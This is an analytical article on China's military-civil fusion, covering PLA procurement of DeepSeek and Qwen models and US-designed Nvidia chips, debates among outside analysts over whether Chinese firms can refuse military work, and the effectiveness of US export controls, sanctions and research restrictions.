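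The PLA appears to have favoured DeepSeek in 2025. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated use of DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that runs AI mainly on Huawei chips and is eligible for classified work. Jamestown infers that traditional suppliers could not meet the demand, but a single large award could equally reflect a lower price or a better product.

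There is less evidence that the developers helped directly. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military, but a tender that names a downloadable model does not establish that its developer took part. The two House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

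PLA researchers have doubts about using these models in combat. The Jamestown Foundation cites experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy who considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms and warned that another DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, but Reuters could not verify this. The evidence that the models are being used is strongest for office work, translation and experiments.

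### Demand for US-designed chips

Some of the civilian technology that PLA buyers want is American. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. A July 2024 request sought computing time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 processors. McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter limits on chip sales to China, say that hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 sought advanced US-designed hardware, but that they cannot judge how widely the PLA uses it.

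In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, a report from the business-intelligence company WireScreen, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced 374 companies involved in the chip trade, including shell companies. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA units and academies sought specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800. Costello concludes that the controls caused shortages but did not stop the PLA from getting the chips. Most of these records show only that a buyer sought the chips, since a notice that names a chip does not prove delivery.

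Patents provide some evidence of actual use. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the Seven Sons and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology that mentioned A100 chips, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the institutions had obtained the Nvidia chips before the 2022 export ban. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand products enable nothing new.

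Purchases by civilian universities are harder to interpret. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS argues that such buyers can obscure military ties, but the purposes stated in its examples include medical AI and a smart classroom.

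PLA researchers also use American AI models. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. In such cases the PLA depends on civilian AI that military-civil fusion cannot supply, because the companies that make it are outside China.

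## How analysts outside China interpret the link

Most analysts outside China agree that the PLA wants civilian AI and gets some of it. They disagree about whether Chinese companies can refuse to help, how much of their technology reaches the PLA, and whether relying on civilian industry gives rivals a way to hold the PLA back. Outsiders can check little of this directly. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), testimony from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes the subject as mostly intangible, fast-changing and "shrouded in secrecy". Because analysts cannot see the PLA's software, they often rely on what Chinese leaders say they want.

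### The claim that Chinese companies cannot refuse

Senior officials in the first Trump administration made the broadest claim, that companies and researchers in China must share their technology with the military. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that companies had to do so "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told a Silicon Valley audience in January 2020 that researchers had the same duty, "under penalty of law". Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued on his website, New Paradigms Forum, that the law and the state's coercive power leave no one within Beijing's reach any choice. If that is right, foreign customers, investors and research partners should presume that any Chinese company or university supplies the PLA.

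The State Department's 2020 web page *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* presents fusion as the Communist Party's way of making China the first country to move to "intelligent warfare". China's own 2019 white paper does not connect fusion to intelligentized warfare. The page's wording on companies is milder than Pompeo's. It states that fusion "allows a growing number of civilian enterprises" to do classified military research and produce weapons, and a company permitted to bid for secret work is in a very different position from one that must hand over its technology.

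In CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai found no statute that makes participation in military-civil fusion compulsory. The investor Peter Thiel had said that a constitutional amendment required all research in China to be shared with the PLA. Kania and Laskai traced this claim to a 2017 change in the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members and lists fusion among seven strategies. The National Security Law of 2015 obliges companies and citizens to safeguard national security. Officials could stretch that duty to cover defence technology, but the law does not explicitly require this. China's legislature put a law on fusion on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but made little progress over the next two years.

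Kania and Laskai accept that the party-state could force a company to give up a particular invention even without a law. They doubt this would work as a general method, because a weapons system may have tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers. In the destroyer example, officials could seize a company's program for recognizing ships, but the navy would still need the company's engineers to adapt it to military sensors and keep it updated. Companies also stall, as the ride-hailing company Didi did when China's internet regulator asked for user data and it supplied paper printouts instead of usable files.

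Pence and Pompeo were therefore wrong about the law but right that Beijing can coerce a company. Showing that compulsion is routine would require a series of cases in which companies gave the PLA technology against their will. The purchasing records instead suggest that companies respond to incentives, since PLA buyers advertise, take bids and pay.

The Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), relies less on law. Its passage on AI lists conferences, research funding, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks as the main fusion mechanisms. According to the report, the PLA uses them to "ensure" that academic and commercial researchers give military projects "robust, continuous support". The report also describes the same mechanisms as giving the PLA "an opportunity"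 to incorporate private breakthroughs. "Opportunity" better describes what a conference or an industrial park offers. The passage names no AI system that reached the PLA this way.

The Department of Defense also infers future capabilities from Chinese intentions. It says the PLA's ambition for an intelligentized force implicitly rests on its "vision" for advanced chips, then predicts that such chips will "almost certainly" support faster command decisions and highly efficient logistics. Yet by the department's own account, China was behind in the most advanced graphics processors through 2024, and the PLA was still developing the theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare. The report likewise describes how large language models could help write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor propaganda, rather than how PLA units have used them. Test results or accounts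 of units using the systems in exercises would be much stronger evidence.

### Barriers between the PLA and private companies

Kania and Laskai regard fusion as "primarily aspirational". In their view, Xi made it a national strategy because earlier reforms had stalled, so the attention he gives it is a sign of weakness. State-owned defence enterprises have kept their monopolies. Private companies that want military work must satisfy licensing and secrecy rules, and many can earn more from civilian customers. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not obtain the necessary licences. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left the US stock market and relisted in China, apparently to demonstrate its loyalty. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also had reason to be wary, because visible military work could damage their business abroad.

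Government money has not clearly solved the problem. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 fusion investment funds that China had set up since 2015, with expected funding of over $68.5 billion. Some funds may never have raised or spent the money they announced, and others may have passed money back to the state-owned defence industry.

Chinese experts estimated that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. This is good evidence against the idea that nearly every company takes part, but weaker evidence about how much the PLA relies on civilian AI, because a few suppliers may be enough. If China had 50,000 such companies, 2 percent would be 1,000, and the PLA could gain a great deal if those included the best drone makers and software developers.

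The estimate is also old. Nontraditional vendors won many contracts in the award notices from 2023 and 2024, so the PLA is no longer as cut off from commercial technology as Kania and Laskai described. But state enterprises still took most of the money, which supports their point about entrenched suppliers. They expected participation to grow, and by 2023 Kania was giving fusion more weight. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her testimony to Congress's US-China commission, she called it a "consequential component" of China's strategy to catch up with the United States and thought it might have particular impact in fields such as AI. If companies without state money behind them won a series of large contracts for core combat systems, that would be the clearest sign that the old barriers had fallen.

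The description of a closed system fits universities less well. Kania and Laskai report that several hundred Chinese universities receive military funding, teach military students, do defence research or have set up units for such work. A foreign researcher therefore has more reason to ask about military ties when working with a Chinese university than when buying from a typical Chinese technology company.

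Ryan Martinson, an American specialist on the Chinese navy, challenges the sceptics in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (The Diplomat, 2026), arguing that Beijing hid the policy after foreign criticism but continued it. Shandong province's fusion commission still had a working office in 2025. Guangdong's 2021 five-year plan contained almost nothing about fusion, but an appendix mentioned a separate provincial fusion plan that has never been made public. In Qingdao, a marine laboratory founded with the PLA Navy Submarine Academy dropped fusion from its name but continued to work on undersea warfare.

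Arguments about concealment can become impossible to disprove if they count both a leader's speech about fusion and his silence as evidence for it. Martinson largely avoids this problem by pointing to offices and laboratories that other researchers can look up. Their existence shows that the effort continued, but not how much technology it delivered. His warning about official texts also applies to alarming ones, since a leader may promise more in a speech than the PLA can achieve.

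Masaaki Yatsuzuka, the Japanese defence ministry researcher, argued in 2019 that power in intelligent warfare depends on a nation's overall science and technology. American writers mostly ask which companies work for the PLA and whether they have a choice. If Yatsuzuka is right, a strong AI industry could help the PLA through trained graduates, cheap components and published research, even where no company signs a contract. He also doubted how far the PLA had distinguished intelligent from informatized war, which suggests that China might have the resources before it knows how to use them. A country with excellent civilian AI whose military still couldn't use it would be a strong counterexample to his view.

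### Reliance as a weakness

Some American writers think the United States should disrupt fusion. Captain Alexander Farrow of the US Air Force recommends this in *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, where he argues that China invests in advanced technology for economic growth and uses fusion to convert the results quickly into military strength.

How well foreign restrictions would work depends on what the PLA relies on. Foreign governments have little power to stop a Chinese software company from serving the Chinese army. They have more control over American chips, and American companies can restrict access to their models. Reuters reported that PLA researchers have used the outputs of American models to train their own systems. But chips still reach PLA buyers through intermediaries, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that a unit has already downloaded. The Department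 of Defense also describes Chinese attempts to work around the lag in graphics processors, including research on chips that use light.

In the Foreign Affairs essay *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point to the PLA's shortage of military data, such as classified images of equipment and the electronic signatures of radars. They identify this as a weakness that exists without any foreign action.

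The same essay gives a reason to doubt that chip controls will do much in the short term. Bresnick and colleagues write that the PLA is experimenting with the AI it already has and expects small improvements to add up. A laboratory that wants a quick prototype may manage with older processors. The case for exploiting China's reliance would weaken considerably if Chinese chips and models proved good enough for most of what the PLA wants to do.

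Bresnick and colleagues also write that "the PLA is delivering" and cite swarms it is developing to track and attack targets. Their evidence comes largely from purchase requests, and their longer study acknowledged that these do not show whether the PLA adopted anything.

### How far fusion resembles the American system

In a 2019 article in The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, Kania pointed out both parallels and differences between the two countries. Kania and Laskai add that Chinese scholars use the term 军民融合 (military-civil fusion) for the American system too, and that Chinese leaders and experts consider the United States the most "fused" country of all. The PLA has run technology competitions modelled on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It also set up a small team in Shenzhen to find commercial technology,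 much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does.

The Chinese and American militaries also want similar technology. Bresnick and colleagues found PLA requests for large numbers of small, cheap drones, which they compare to the Pentagon's Replicator programme. Other requests resembled the American plan to connect the sensors, command centres and weapons of every service.

According to Kania and Laskai, the Chinese government has used these parallels to accuse Washington of hypocrisy for condemning in China what the United States does at home. This is a fair answer to the complaint that China buys from commercial companies, but not to complaints about theft or coercion.

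State media have attacked the Pentagon's assessments more broadly. Three days after the 2025 report came out, *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, 2025), published in China Daily, called it rushed, outdated and inconsistent about whether China was a threat. The criticism of its age is fair, since the passage on AI mostly covers 2024 and misses the PLA's requests for DeepSeek in 2025. But newer data would probably have strengthened the Pentagon's case that civilian AI reaches the PLA.

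China's military-civil fusion differs most from American practice when a company refuses military work. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, contrasts voluntary participation in the United States with China's mix of private innovation and centralized oversight. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and continued to pursue other Pentagon work. An American company can also take the government to court or complain to the press, which is much harder in China. The Communist Party has committees inside technology companies, and the state can make cheap finance depend on serving party goals.

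American companies can also face consequences for refusing their government. In March 2026 Bresnick and colleagues reported that Washington had declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred it from supporting the US government. They linked the decision to failed negotiations and warned that such disputes could harm national security. The US government had used its power as a customer to exclude a company, whereas Pence and Pompeo accused China of forcing companies to participate.

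Kania and Laskai argue that weak legal protection also hurts military-civil fusion. A company that fears losing its technology to a state-owned enterprise has good reason to avoid defence work. Party control may therefore give Beijing more power over any single company but make companies in general less willing to take part. Evidence that Chinese companies regularly decline PLA work without penalty would make the two systems look more alike.

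### Export controls, sanctions and research restrictions

From the 1990s, the United States tried to separate civilian from military buyers in China by approving exports of dual-use goods for civilian purposes and refusing those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. But on 7 October 2022, it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole.

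Brian Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), uses the term distinguishability for how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. He argues that this depends on the country as well as the technology. When companies are subordinate to the state and civilian and military industries mix, foreign governments cannot tell which buyers are harmless, so they become more fearful and restrict more buyers, which worsens the rivalry.

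In Kot's account, US restrictions depend on how Washington perceives China, so fusion could provoke broad restrictions even if it delivered little to the PLA. He cautions that he studied only one case. China's growing power could also explain the tighter rules, and the two are hard to separate because both developed over the same decades.

McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data faced no US sanctions. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research group, supports adding more of them to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. FDD (2025) predicted that new listings would "stymie" China's efforts to blur civilian and military business, and called for closer screening of American investment abroad.

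The award notices give reasons to doubt that listing suppliers is effective. iFlytek has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019, yet its offshoot iFlytek Digital won PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. The department added the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering in December 2022, and the institute won five contracts over the next two years. Listing may have deprived these suppliers of American components and made their products worse, which a count of contracts would not reveal, but it didn't stop them from selling to the PLA. Many other vendors are small and new, so officials would have to keep identifying the firms that replace listed ones.

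McFaul and Bresnick argued in April 2026 that limits on computing power avoid the need to identify each supplier, citing PLA requests for advanced US-designed hardware. The requests show that the PLA wants the chips, but not how widely it uses them. Records of military projects that failed or ran late for lack of processors would make the argument much stronger.

Country-wide limits also affect hospitals, universities and companies with no military customers. US officials said they did not intend to hold back China's economy, but Kot quotes an analyst who expected economic costs "well out of proportion" to the stated security concerns. Kot adds that intense competition can disrupt international talks on AI risks and push states to deploy untested weapons.

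Restrictions on researchers raise a similar problem. In May 2020 President Trump barred some Chinese students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported fusion. The order defined fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology. Kania and Laskai thought this described technology transfer in general. Such a rule can exclude a harmless student from a listed university and miss someone who passes on technology through an institution with no visible link to fusion. Kania and Laskai warned that sweeping suspicion could disrupt scientific exchanges that the United States needs.

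In testimony to Congress's US-China commission, Weinstein (2021) advised Washington to reduce the risks while continuing to work with China where this served American interests. She proposed a cross-government working group to help departments understand fusion and make effective policy. McFaul and colleagues likewise want restrictions that are based on evidence about particular organizations and let beneficial research continue. Each decision would take more work than under a country-wide ban, and this approach would depend heavily on purchasing records that the PLA can stop publishing.
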